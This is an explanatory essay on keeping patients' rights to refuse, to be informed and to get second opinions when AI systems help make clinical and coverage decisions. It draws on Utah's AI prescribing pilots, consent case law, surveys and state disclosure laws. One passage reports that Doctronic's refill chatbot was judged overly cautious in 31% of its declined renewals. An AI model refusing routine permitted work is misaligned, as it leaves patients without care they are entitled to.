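# Preserving patient refusal and second opinions when AI systems make clinical decisions

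## How AI takes part in clinical decisions and where a patient can object

Hospitals, clinics and insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans, rank possible diagnoses, propose treatments and help decide what an insurance plan pays for. Patients who disagree with a doctor have long been able to refuse treatment, get a second opinion, or complain and appeal. Those protections developed around decisions that a person made and could explain. They are harder to use when software made part of the decision, especially if nobody told the patient that software was involved.

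How much harder AI makes it for a patient to object depends on what the software does. *AI involvement* means any part an AI system plays in a diagnosis, treatment plan or coverage decision, from typing up the visit to making the decision alone.

### Degrees of AI involvement

Background tools are the least involved in clinical decisions. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, for example, listens to the conversation in the consulting room and drafts the doctor's note from it. It can affect care without recommending anything, because the next doctor will read the note, and a symptom left out of it can change a later decision.

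Decision-support software has a larger role in clinical decisions than note-taking software. A doctor types a clinical question into OpenEvidence, gets an answer drawn from the medical literature, and then decides what to do. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical licensing board, lists both note-taking software and OpenEvidence among the benefits already available, with the qualifier "when done well". With either tool, the patient deals only with the doctor and may never learn that the tool exists.

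Some AI systems analyze a scan before any person reads it. Transpara, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores mammograms for the likelihood of cancer. In a large Swedish screening trial, the score also determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, with two assigned to the highest-scoring scans. The software did not make the final diagnosis.

Some devices act without a clinician. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. A clinic worker takes the pictures, the software returns a result (see an eye specialist, or come back in a year), and no doctor interprets the images.

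Insurers use coverage algorithms outside the clinic. One, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, the insurer whose subsidiary developed it, calls it a guide, but patients who have sued the company say it decides claims.

That disagreement points to a weakness in any such ladder, which is that the same product can sit on different rungs depending on how people use it. A doctor who signs whatever the software proposes is using decision support almost as an autonomous system. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output in place of one's own judgment, makes this more likely. A patient can't tell from the product's label how much of the decision a person made.

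### Systems that act without a clinician in late 2026

Few AI systems make clinical decisions without a clinician, and the established ones mostly sort patients and leave treatment to people. LumineticsCore and ChestLink are two examples. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European clearance since 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist reading them when it finds nothing wrong. AI prescribing is newer, and Utah is the main example.

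Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. If the agency that regulates a profession agrees, the office can waive a state rule for one company for up to twelve months, with at most two extensions. In January 2026, Doctronic, an AI health company, used such a waiver to launch a chatbot that renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A licensed clinician must have written the original prescription. The chatbot can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

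The plan has three phases. In the first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, the chatbot sends renewals straight to the pharmacist and the company checks 10% of cases. The third relies on random sampling. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs can advance only after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval.

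In the latest public accounts, doctors were still reviewing every case handled by Doctronic's prescription refill chatbot in Utah, the best-known American example of AI prescribing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described this review seven months into the pilot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The pilot's initial term ran only to October 2026, and the Utah Office of AI Policy says that renewal is not automatic and that it must decide whether to extend the pilot.

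The early figures come from Doctronic's own reviewing physicians, which is a reason not to rely on them too heavily. Fierce Healthcare reported that over the first five months, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In total, the first or second doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. When the chatbot declined to renew, reviewers found it overly cautious 31% of the time.

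Utah officials told the medical board that reviewers agree with Doctronic's chatbot about as often as they agree with each other, which is somewhat reassuring. But for Legion Health, a company with a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs, the Utah Office of AI Policy requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests before doctors can switch to reviewing them after the fact. If both figures count disagreement in the same way, Doctronic's 91% is well below that threshold, and two human doctors would miss it too. Once Doctronic checks only a tenth of cases, most renewals of the kind doctors now question will go out without a doctor reviewing them.

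The chatbot can work from a dispensing record, which shows what pharmacies have handed out. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what such a record can leave out: laboratory results, blood pressure trends, allergies, and notes from a recent visit at which a doctor may have stopped the drug. The memorandum still advises against requiring access to full records, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict rule could shut many of them out. It recommends that Doctronic ask for the patient's consent to fetch the records or offer a free video appointment, and write down the reason if she declines. She can decline and still get her refill, in which case she may be the only one in the exchange who knows that her doctor stopped the drug.

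Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed an April letter of protest, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the board wanted the pilot suspended. Its head told Perrone that members had learned of the launch from the news. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found possible weaknesses under hostile use. A doctor was checking every case during that period, so the record is weak evidence of how the service will perform without that check.

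Newer pilots also diagnose. Nolla Health's system assesses mild acne in adults, chooses a skin treatment, and is now in use with some patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Two doctors must approve each prescription in the opening stage. Expect Fitness has permission to provide physical therapy assessments and exercises, and August AI has permission to handle refills. Utah has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

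In these pilots, a patient who wants to object can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, which hospital software rarely allows. A reporter who tried Doctronic for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) got a refusal from the chatbot and then a video call with a doctor.

Other protections are weaker. Every refill carries a licensed physician's name, even in the second phase, when that physician may have approved the chatbot's protocol without ever seeing the request. A patient therefore can't tell from the name whether a doctor reviewed her request. Doctronic's terms of service also stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the Utah Office of AI Policy proposed striking the waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. By October it was addressing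 liability in new contracts. Its *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm that its system's outputs cause.

### Four things a patient may want

Objecting to an AI system's decision can mean several things, and proposals for safeguards tend not to distinguish them. Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026), in *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, ask that a practitioner, a patient or a patient's proxy should be able to question and reject an AI system's decision. This is sensible, but a doctor who rejects an output usually thinks it is wrong, while a patient may accept that it is correct and still not want the operation.

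*Informed refusal* is a capable patient's decision to decline a test or treatment after hearing the risks of declining. A capable patient has *capacity*, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular medical decision. A person can have capacity to decide about a blood test but not about heart surgery. The law requires the clinician to tell the patient every *material fact*, meaning a fact that would matter to the patient's decision. Whether AI involvement is a material fact is a separate legal question.

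A patient may want the treatment and object only to the use of AI. She is then asking for *human-only care*, in which people diagnose her and plan her treatment without an AI system's output.

A patient may also want a *second opinion*, which is a fresh assessment of a diagnosis or plan by a person or system that the first assessment did not influence. A second opinion can still fail through *shared error*, where the first and second readers both get a case wrong.

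Finally, the patient may want to challenge a decision she thinks is wrong and have it corrected. Her practical ability to do this is called *contestability*. Contesting an automated decision usually requires *human review*, which means reconsideration by a person with the authority to change the decision, not a call-centre worker who can only read out the result.

A patient may have any one of these four ways to object without the other three. For example, at a hospital that runs software on every scan, a patient might be able to refuse surgery but not the software's analysis of her images. Her health plan might not pay for a second radiologist's reading, and the hospital might not amend the finding in her record.

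A prescription refill service might let a patient ask for a human doctor but offer no other recourse. If the AI denies her refill and the doctor does too, she has received human-only care but has no further way to contest the decision. The right to refuse treatment doesn't help her, because she wants the treatment.

A patient with money can buy a second opinion almost anywhere, but an insurer that has denied her nursing-home stay may ignore the new doctor's letter and run her next claim through the same algorithm. A patient can also have an error corrected without getting a second opinion or being able to refuse the algorithm's use. For example, an appeals clerk may fix a mistyped diagnosis code and reverse a denial without a doctor examining the patient again.

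A patient can refuse care she is offered, such as a biopsy, but the right to refuse doesn't help her when a system denies her care or coverage. She also can't refuse or ask for an option she never sees. Olenski (2026), in *AI is forcing healthcare to decide whose autonomy it will protect*, writes that software may have narrowed the choices before they reach the patient, by settling which appointment a clinic offers or what a summary of her record omits.

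### A patient with a lung nodule

Ruth, an invented 62-year-old patient, has a CT scan for a cough that won't clear. An AI system marks a solid nine-millimetre nodule and rates it as probable cancer. Her doctor looks at the scan, agrees, and advises a biopsy, in which a specialist passes a needle through the chest wall to take a sample. The biopsy would probably show whether the nodule is cancer, but it can collapse the lung.

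Ruth would rather wait three months and repeat the scan to see whether the nodule grows. For a solid nodule of this size found by chance, the guidelines of the Fleischner Society, an international body of chest-imaging specialists, include a three-month scan among the options, along with biopsy and a PET scan. The danger is that if the nodule is cancer, it will go untreated for three more months.

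She could object at several points, and something different stands in her way at each.

| Point | What Ruth could ask for | What would stop her |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | That no AI system reads it | Nobody mentions the software, which runs on every scan |
| Before her doctor forms a view | That the doctor reads the scan before seeing the rating | She isn't in the room, and the rating arrives with the images |
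| When the doctor advises a biopsy | To decline it and repeat the scan | Fear, or never hearing that waiting is an option |
| After the advice | A second radiologist | Cost, delay, and a referral letter that opens with "probable cancer" |
| Once the rating is in her record | A correction | She doesn't know what the system relied on, or who can change the entry |
| When she books the repeat scan | That her insurer pay for it | A coverage algorithm may reject it, and the letter may not explain why |

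Ruth's doctor's agreement with the rating is hard to interpret. If the doctor studied the images before seeing the rating, Ruth has two separate judgments. If the rating came first, the doctor may have mostly endorsed it, and Ruth can't tell which happened. Even two separate readings could share an error, for instance if the nodule is a scar from an old infection that looks like a tumour to both the software and the doctor.

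Ruth's right to object is strongest when she declines the biopsy, because a doctor may not put a needle into a capable adult who says no. But declining leaves the words "probable cancer" in her record, where the next doctor and the insurer will find them. She can also refuse without believing that the AI system is wrong. She may accept that the nodule is probably cancer and still prefer to wait, and a second radiologist who confirms the rating doesn't address that preference.

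## Informed refusal and what patients must be told about AI

Ruth can refuse the biopsy because treating a patient without consent is a wrong in itself under American and British law, even if the treatment would have helped. Courts recognised this right to refuse before they required doctors to explain what a patient would be accepting or refusing. Most of the argument about AI concerns the duty to explain.

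### The right to refuse

American courts usually trace the right to refuse treatment to *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914). Mary Schloendorff went into hospital with a stomach complaint, and a doctor found a lump. She agreed to an examination under ether but, by her account, told the staff that she didn't want an operation. A surgeon removed the tumour while she was unconscious. Gangrene developed in her arm afterwards, and she lost several fingers. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a mentally competent adult has the right to decide what happens to his own body, and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. Schloendorff still lost, because she had sued the hospital and the court held that a charity wasn't liable for what its surgeons did. Later courts kept Cardozo's principle but abandoned the protection for charities.

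In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), the parents of Nancy Cruzan, who had been in a vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, wanted to remove the feeding tube keeping her alive. The US Supreme Court assumed, for the purposes of the case, that the Constitution protects a competent person's refusal even of food and water through a tube. But it ruled five to four that Missouri could require clear and convincing evidence that Cruzan herself would have refused, which her parents didn't have. Friends later recalled what she had said, a state judge accepted their accounts, and she died that December after doctors withdrew the tube.

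In the English case *Re B* (2002), Ms B, a 43-year-old former social worker, was paralysed from the neck down and needed a ventilator to breathe. She asked her doctors to switch it off, and they refused. The judge, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, found that Ms B had capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully, and awarded her £100. Ms B moved to another hospital, where doctors withdrew the ventilator and she died. Butler-Sloss warned doctors not to confuse a patient's capacity with the gravity of her decision. The warning also applies to AI, because a doctor who works with very accurate software may come to see a patient who rejects its advice as confused, even though the accuracy of a recommendation has no bearing on whether she can understand and weigh the choice.

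A refusal binds the doctor if the patient has capacity, nobody has pressured her into it, and it covers the treatment the doctor now proposes. She doesn't need a good reason, or any reason. If she refuses without knowing the risks, she has still refused, but her doctor may have failed in a duty to inform her.

The right to refuse treatment has limits, though none of them applies to Ruth. In an emergency, a doctor may treat a patient who is unconscious or otherwise unable to decide, but under *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the D.C. Circuit ruling that shaped American consent law, the doctor should try to get a relative's consent if there is time. A conscious, capable patient can refuse even in an emergency. When a patient lacks capacity, someone else decides, guided by what the patient would have wanted or by the patient's interests. Parents decide for young children, but courts can overrule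 them, as they do when Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a transfusion that their child needs to survive. Danger to other people can also outweigh a refusal. Health officials can isolate someone with infectious tuberculosis, and in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) the US Supreme Court upheld a fine for refusing a smallpox vaccination.

### What a doctor must explain

Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI clerk with severe back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, proposed spinal surgery without mentioning the risk of paralysis, which he later put at about 1%. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence told her it was no more serious than any other. The day after surgery, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he couldn't move his legs. Nine years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that mentioning the risk was bad practice because it might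 deter patients from surgery they needed.

The trial judge ruled for Spence without letting the jury decide. The D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial and rejected the rule that most American courts then followed, under which doctors had to disclose only what other doctors customarily disclosed. The judges held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant in deciding whether to have the treatment. Doctors must disclose the treatment's hazards, the alternatives, and the likely result of doing nothing. They needn't mention every remote risk, or dangers that people of average sophistication already know about.

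*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) describes American states as roughly evenly divided between the reasonable patient's test and the older test, which requires doctors to disclose only what a reasonable doctor would in the circumstances. Some states also limit the duty to disclose to surgery and other invasive procedures. The choice of test matters for any new practice. If doctors don't usually tell patients about diagnostic software, a doctor who says nothing about it meets the reasonable doctor's test.

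Britain adopted a patient's test for what doctors must disclose in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was expecting a large baby. Diabetic women have a 9 to 10% chance of the baby's shoulders sticking during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, partly because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did stick, and lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy. The UK Supreme Court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. On that reasoning, a patient who tells her doctor that she distrusts diagnostic software has a stronger claim to be told about its use than one who has never raised the subject.

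In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the same court limited which alternatives a doctor must disclose. Neil McCulloch, 39, died after fluid built up around his heart. His cardiologist hadn't discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with him because she didn't consider them appropriate in his case. The judges held that a doctor must tell the patient about every reasonable alternative, but that the doctor decides which alternatives are reasonable, as long as a responsible body of medical opinion supports that judgment. The Fleischner guidelines include a repeat scan in three months as an option, so a British doctor would struggle to justify not telling Ruth about it.

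All these patients had accepted or received treatment. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the Supreme Court of California extended the duty to a patient who said no. A lower court in the same case had coined the term "informed refusal" for this situation. Rena Truman saw her family doctor, Claude Thomas, for six years and never had a smear test for cervical cancer. Thomas testified that he had often told her she needed one, and that she put it off because of the cost, which the Santa Cruz Sentinel (1980) reported as $6. His records contained no mention of this, and he admitted that he had never specifically told her the risk of going without the test. In 1969 another doctor found a tumour too advanced for surgery, and she died the next year, aged 30.

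Thomas argued that a patient who rejects advice should ask about the consequences herself. The Supreme Court of California disagreed by four votes to three, because people who decline a test know no more medicine than people who accept one. If a test carries no risk, the doctor need not say much about it until the patient indicates she will decline, and must then tell her the material risks of going without. If the test is itself risky, the doctor should always explain what could happen if she declines. A biopsy can collapse a lung, so Ruth's doctor would have to explain the danger of waiting whether or not she seemed reluctant. The dissenting judges predicted that doctors would spend most of their day explaining tests to healthy people.

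This duty applies only when a doctor has recommended something. In the California Court of Appeal's *Scalere v. Stenson* (1989), the doctor had proposed no further treatment after surgery, and the judges found no duty to disclose. On this reasoning, if software drops a test before anyone suggests it, nobody has to tell the patient about it. She might still sue for malpractice, but she would have to show that omitting the test fell below professional standards.

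To win a disclosure case, a patient must show that the doctor left out a risk, that the risk came about and caused harm, and that knowing about it would have changed the patient's decision. The D.C. Circuit asked what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided, because it didn't trust what patients said in hindsight. In *Truman*, the family had to prove both that a prudent person would have taken the smear test and that Rena Truman herself would have taken it in time. The British judges asked what Nadine Montgomery would have done, and found that she would have chosen a caesarean.

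### Whether AI involvement is a material fact

Suppose Ruth's doctor explains the collapsed lung, the three-month wait and the danger of an untreated cancer, but doesn't mention the software. Cohen, a Harvard law professor, concludes that in most such cases an American court would find no breach. Doctors draw on many things they don't mention to patients, such as lectures, journal articles and how their recent patients fared. If AI is another such input, its use isn't material under either test.

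Cohen also considers several comparisons that are more favorable to the patient. AI might resemble a substitute doctor, as in *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), where New Jersey's highest court let a patient sue after other members of a medical group operated on him in place of the surgeon he had asked for. That case concerned who performed an operation, though, and courts have said much less about who formed an opinion. AI might instead resemble a conflict of interest, as in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), where a doctor hid his plan to develop a cell line from the patient's spleen. But hospitals usually adopt AI to help patients. Finally, a doctor's need for AI might reveal a lack of expertise. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor* (1996), Wisconsin's highest court held that a surgeon's inexperience could be material, but most courts have rejected that view.

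Cohen doesn't think opacity alone obliges doctors to tell patients about AI either. A doctor who recommends aspirin doesn't usually admit not knowing how it works. But the doctor does need good grounds for believing that it works, and a regulator's review or a clinical trial can provide them. A doctor who chose treatments with a Magic 8-Ball would have no such grounds, and a reasonable patient would want to know that.

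Cohen finds a duty to disclose easier to defend in four exceptional cases: when a patient asks about AI and the doctor misleads her, when the AI has the main role in the decision, when a hospital uses it in a way that conflicts with the patient's interests (such as to save money), and when the doctor lacks good grounds for trusting it. If courts or legislatures change the law, Cohen would have them concentrate on doctors who lack such grounds and on doctors whose hospital or insurer limits their freedom to depart from the AI's recommendation.

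Doctors may quite often lack good grounds for trusting an AI system. Capella, in *How does Generative AI Affect Patients' Rights?*, describes European clinicians using general-purpose chatbots for clinical tasks, although these were not designed or approved as medical devices. Capella also cites a survey of Dutch hospitals in which only 29% could say how often they retested or recalibrated their AI models. A doctor at one of the other hospitals would find it hard to explain why a model that worked at launch still deserves trust.

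Courts have had few chances to test Cohen's analysis. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that there was still little case law and that current doctrine doesn't require disclosure of AI in most cases. She made exceptions for when the patient asks directly and when the AI is material to a surgical or treatment decision.

Rodriguez (2026) takes the opposite view in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, published in the *Michigan Law Review*. The article opens with a patient whose doctor says an MRI shows no tumour. Weeks later the patient learns that an algorithm had ruled out cancer. Rodriguez argues that the use of something other than a person to make a judgment is itself a material fact under the reasonable patient's test, because courts already care who decides in cases where a hospital swaps surgeons, lets trainees take part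 or sends a scan elsewhere for reading.

The proposed Algorithmic Disclosure Rule would require doctors to disclose the use of AI when it plays a meaningful part in diagnosis or treatment, rather than serving as a background tool. Doctors wouldn't have to explain how the AI works, and patients would have no right to veto its use or to receive human-only care.

Cohen is probably right about current law. But the comparison with lectures and journal articles is weak for software like Ruth's, because the AI rating is a finding about her own nodule. That makes it closer to a report from a consulting radiologist. Disclosure can also be justified without a new rule. Ruth's doctor must explain the danger of waiting, and if the doctor's estimate of that danger comes mainly from the software, the estimate's source and error rate affect how much weight she should give it.

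Rodriguez's rule is hard to apply because someone must decide when AI has become a "meaningful participant". Ruth's doctor may not know how much the rating influenced the advice to have a biopsy. A duty that depends on the doctor's state of mind would be hard to enforce. It would be simpler to require disclosure whenever software produces a diagnosis, a risk rating or a treatment recommendation for an individual patient, whatever the doctor does with it.

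### What patients know and what doctors report

Under the reasonable-patient test, it matters how patients would respond to knowing about AI. Cohen suggested describing a recommendation to two groups, mentioning the AI to only one, and seeing whether the groups decide differently. The surveys here instead mostly measured whether patients want to be told.

Most people want to be told when AI is used in their care. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). For scans and for diagnosis, 81% wanted to know, and 56% wanted to know even if AI only scheduled the appointment. In *Disclosure of AI Use in Radiology*, Briody, Singh and colleagues found that 96% of patients wanted to know if AI interpreted their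 images, though this was a voluntary questionnaire at a single centre.

Few patients believe that they have encountered AI in their care. In the Pew survey, 16% said that, to the best of their knowledge, a provider had used it, 37% said no and 46% weren't sure. People with a postgraduate degree were more likely to say yes than those who had at most finished high school (25% against 11%), but the share who weren't sure barely varied with education. 53% thought they had little or no say over whether a provider uses AI, and 63% wanted more say, three times the share who were comfortable with the say they had.

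Commentators have compared the 16% with a figure of 81% for doctors from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The association gave physicians a list of 17 uses of AI and asked which they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72% picked at least one, and another 9% were uncertain which uses their practice offered. The association labelled the combined 81% "any awareness or use". In its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, it described the same total as over 80% of physicians who "now use AI professionally".

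The better figure for use is therefore 72%, a real rise from 38% in 2023, although the list has grown since then. Much of this use does not involve diagnosis. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care, and only 17% of physicians reported using AI to assist with diagnosis.

The two surveys can't show how many patients are unaware that AI was used in their care, because they measure different things. A doctor who occasionally uses AI to summarise research counts as a user, even though many of her patients could truthfully say that it played no part in their care. The doctors' figure may also miss software that a hospital runs without asking them. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter, cites federal data showing that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their records systems in 2024. Some of the patients who answered "no"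 are probably wrong.

The 46% who weren't sure matter more for refusal than the gap between the two headline figures, because a patient can't question a tool or raise her distrust of it if she doesn't know whether anyone is using it. Their uncertainty is also somewhat relevant legally, since a doctor doesn't have to disclose what patients commonly know, and AI's part in a particular patient's care clearly isn't common knowledge.

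Even so, a fact is material only if patients would treat it as significant when deciding about a biopsy, not merely if they want to know it. A patient could want to know that AI had drafted a letter and still have the operation. Until somebody runs Cohen's experiment on real decisions, the surveys are better evidence for a disclosure policy than for a lawsuit.

### Disclosure laws in force

Legislatures can require disclosure without waiting for the courts to decide what is material. The United States has no national rule requiring providers to disclose every use of AI in a patient's care, as Ashoo notes, and state laws differ widely.

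| Law | In force since | What the provider must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | January 2025 | Label messages about a patient's clinical information that generative AI produced, and say how to reach a human | No label if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message |
| Illinois HB 1806 | August 2025 | Tell therapy clients in writing about AI and its purpose, and get their consent, if a session is recorded or transcribed | Psychotherapy only |
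| Texas SB 1188 | September 2025 | Tell patients when a practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | No set wording, and no consent |
| Texas HB 149 | January 2026 | Tell patients about AI "used in relation to health care service or treatment" | A general notice by the first day of service can be enough |

In California, Ruth probably wouldn't be told about the software. AB 3030 covers communications generated by AI, not a program's rating of a nodule. Even if a chatbot drafted the letter with her result, her doctor could read it and send it without the AI disclaimer. This exemption usefully gives clinicians a reason to check what AI writes, but it applies whether they skim the message or review it carefully. It also assumes that a doctor who has reviewed a message has applied her own judgment to it, which is sometimes untrue because of automation bias.

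Ruth would do better in Texas, where SB 1188 covers the use of AI for diagnosis. Another Texas law, HB 149, requires a notice telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. Although HB 149 looks broader than SB 1188, that wording suits a chatbot better than software that analyzes a scan in the background, and a link to a web page can satisfy the notice requirement.

Only the Illinois law requires consent to the AI itself. Neither Texas law entitles a patient to have her scan read without AI. Rights to an explanation after an automated decision come from other laws.

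### Whether telling patients helps them

A law can require a notice and still leave the patient no better informed. Cohen imagines a form stating that the doctor consulted many inputs, including "supervised and unsupervised machine learning", which would comply with a duty to disclose but tell the patient almost nothing. Under the Texas rules, a clinic could similarly put one line about AI in the papers every patient signs at the first visit, and Ruth would have agreed to it long before anyone found a nodule. Following the polls literally would make this worse, because patients who received a notice for every scheduling tool would learn to skip the notice about the cancer rating.

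In *Montgomery*, the court held that a doctor doesn't fulfil the duty to inform a patient by bombarding her with technical information or routinely demanding her signature. Providers should therefore disclose AI use less often and closer to the decision. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) proposes that the obligation depend on how serious the physical risk is and whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to act on the information. This test would require disclosure for Ruth's rating but not for scheduling software.

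However, somebody has to assess that risk, and Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* doubts that most healthcare organisations have the staff or the data to do it. It cites a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation, which is linked to an association of hospital technology executives, in which only 8% of organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. This is a serious objection to leaving the decision to each hospital, but a less serious one to a fixed rule covering any software that produces a diagnosis or recommendation for an individual patient, since a hospital can apply such a rule without assessing the risk itself.

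Disclosure could also frighten people away from good advice. HealthDay's *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care* (2026) reports a poll in which 42% of Americans were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* reports that 47% expected AI to worsen relations between patients and doctors and 10% expected it to improve them. If the software is more accurate than the doctor alone, a patient who rejects its advice out of distrust may come to harm.

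But William Spence gave much the same reason for not disclosing the risk of paralysis. The D.C. Circuit held that a doctor may not stay silent merely because the truth might lead a patient to forgo treatment the doctor thinks she needs. It allowed silence only where disclosure would threaten the patient's well-being, for instance by leaving her too distraught to decide rationally. AI involvement isn't a risk in the way that paralysis is, so the ruling doesn't settle whether doctors must disclose it, but the court's reasoning applies well. Polls about AI in general are also weak evidence of what a patient will do when her own doctor explains a particular result. And silence can do harm if she finds out later, as Rodriguez's MRI patient did.

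Doctors show little interest in disclosure rules. The AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and make them more likely to adopt it. Clear liability rules came first, and requirements for patient consent and for disclosure came last. The physicians were ranking what would reassure them, which may be quite different from what they think patients deserve to be told. Still, a legal test based on what reasonable doctors tell patients is unlikely to produce much disclosure unless a statute or a professional body pushes doctors to disclose more.

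The hardest objection is that telling patients "we used AI" gives them nothing to act on. Even among people in the Pew survey who knew a provider had used AI in their care, only 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how it was used. Cohen replies that disclosure can work even if patients don't understand it, because a hospital that must disclose that it uses a system may choose the system more carefully. That is plausible, but it helps future patients more than the one being treated.

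Ruth's doctor could give her a more useful disclosure without explaining any computer science. The doctor could tell her that software rated the nodule as probable cancer, whether the doctor had looked at the scan before seeing the rating, how often such ratings are wrong, and what waiting three months would risk. Ruth could then decline the biopsy knowing where the estimate came from, or ask for a second opinion from a radiologist who hasn't seen the rating. But it would be too late for her to object to the software analyzing her scan.

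## Refusing the AI while still receiving care

Ruth's next chance to keep software away from her images is the repeat scan. She could ask the clinic for human-only care, meaning the same scanner and the same radiologists but no AI rating. Her right to decline the biopsy for any reason probably doesn't extend to this request.

A biopsy puts a needle into the patient's body, whereas software only analyses an image, and the law mostly lets professionals decide how to do that. In Britain, according to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, patients can refuse treatment because they distrust AI, but it is less clear that they could stop a laboratory from using AI on slides of their tissue. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* finds no explicit right for EU patients to refuse automated medical decisions, and Article 22 of the EU's data protection law (GDPR)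 mainly concerns decisions in which no person takes part.

The clinic also has different obligations after each refusal. If Ruth declines the biopsy, her doctor only has to refrain from doing it. If she declines the AI but still wants her scan read, the clinic has to arrange for a person to read it.

### The ethical case for refusing AI

In a 2020 article in *Medicine, Health Care and Philosophy*, the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued on three grounds that patients should have a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning.

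One is the physician's role in helping patients form preferences and act on them. Ruth may not know how much a collapsed lung frightens her until her doctor asks. If the doctor arrives with a plan software has already drawn up, they may discuss only whether she accepts it. This is a better argument against AI treatment planning than against AI diagnosis, since whether the nodule is cancer doesn't depend on what Ruth wants.

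Bias and opacity are another ground for refusal. A system may work less well for people like Ruth, and neither she nor her doctor may be able to tell why it produced a particular rating. Human doctors are biased too and can't always explain a hunch, but one doctor's bias affects that doctor's patients, while a widely sold product can repeat the same mistake in hundreds of hospitals. The argument is weaker if the hospital has tested the system on patients like Ruth, so it supports refusing a poorly tested product more than refusing AI in general.

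The remaining ground for refusal is that a patient may have rational concerns about how AI in health care will affect society, even if she doesn't think her own rating is wrong. Similarly, some shoppers who trust the self-checkout to add correctly still avoid it because they want the shop to keep its cashiers.

A reply in the same journal that year accepted the right but not this defence of it. If the right depends on a patient's interest being rational, someone has to decide which interests qualify, which could mean judging her ideology or religion. The reply based the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead. That seems the better foundation, and it matches the law on refusing treatment, which doesn't require patients to give a good reason.

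The reply also limited the right in at least three circumstances:

- when respecting it would conflict with a physician's obligation not to cause a patient unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment
- when the cost of putting it into practice would be too high
- when it would deprive other patients of their own right to adequate care

The limit concerning harm could eliminate the right entirely, because as AI gets more accurate, almost any refusal starts to look like unnecessary harm. The law on alternatives suggests a narrower interpretation. Under *McCulloch*, doctors decide which options are medically reasonable, and patients choose among those. So as long as a radiologist's unaided reading is reasonable care, Ruth should be able to choose it even if the AI would do slightly better. If unaided reading falls below an acceptable standard, a radiologist could decline to offer it, but nobody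 could force Ruth to accept the AI.

In the lecture slides *AI in medicine*, Holm distinguishes liberty, the range of options a person has, from autonomy, the freedom to choose among them. Building AI into equipment can remove the option of human-only care. Ruth could then consent freely to her scan and still have lost an option she would have preferred.

In a 2025 commentary in the *Journal of the Royal Society of Medicine*, Ploug, Holm and three colleagues criticised the EU's AI Act, which classes medical AI as high-risk and puts strict controls on its suppliers and the organisations that use it. According to the Royal Society of Medicine's *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*, they think this approach neglects individual patients' preferences and AI's long-term effects on the health system, and gives patients little power in regulation. They propose rights to request an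 explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to get a second opinion. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2022) had already defended the last of these. They would also let patients refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without their consent, for instance by a program that looks for signs of depression in their social media posts.

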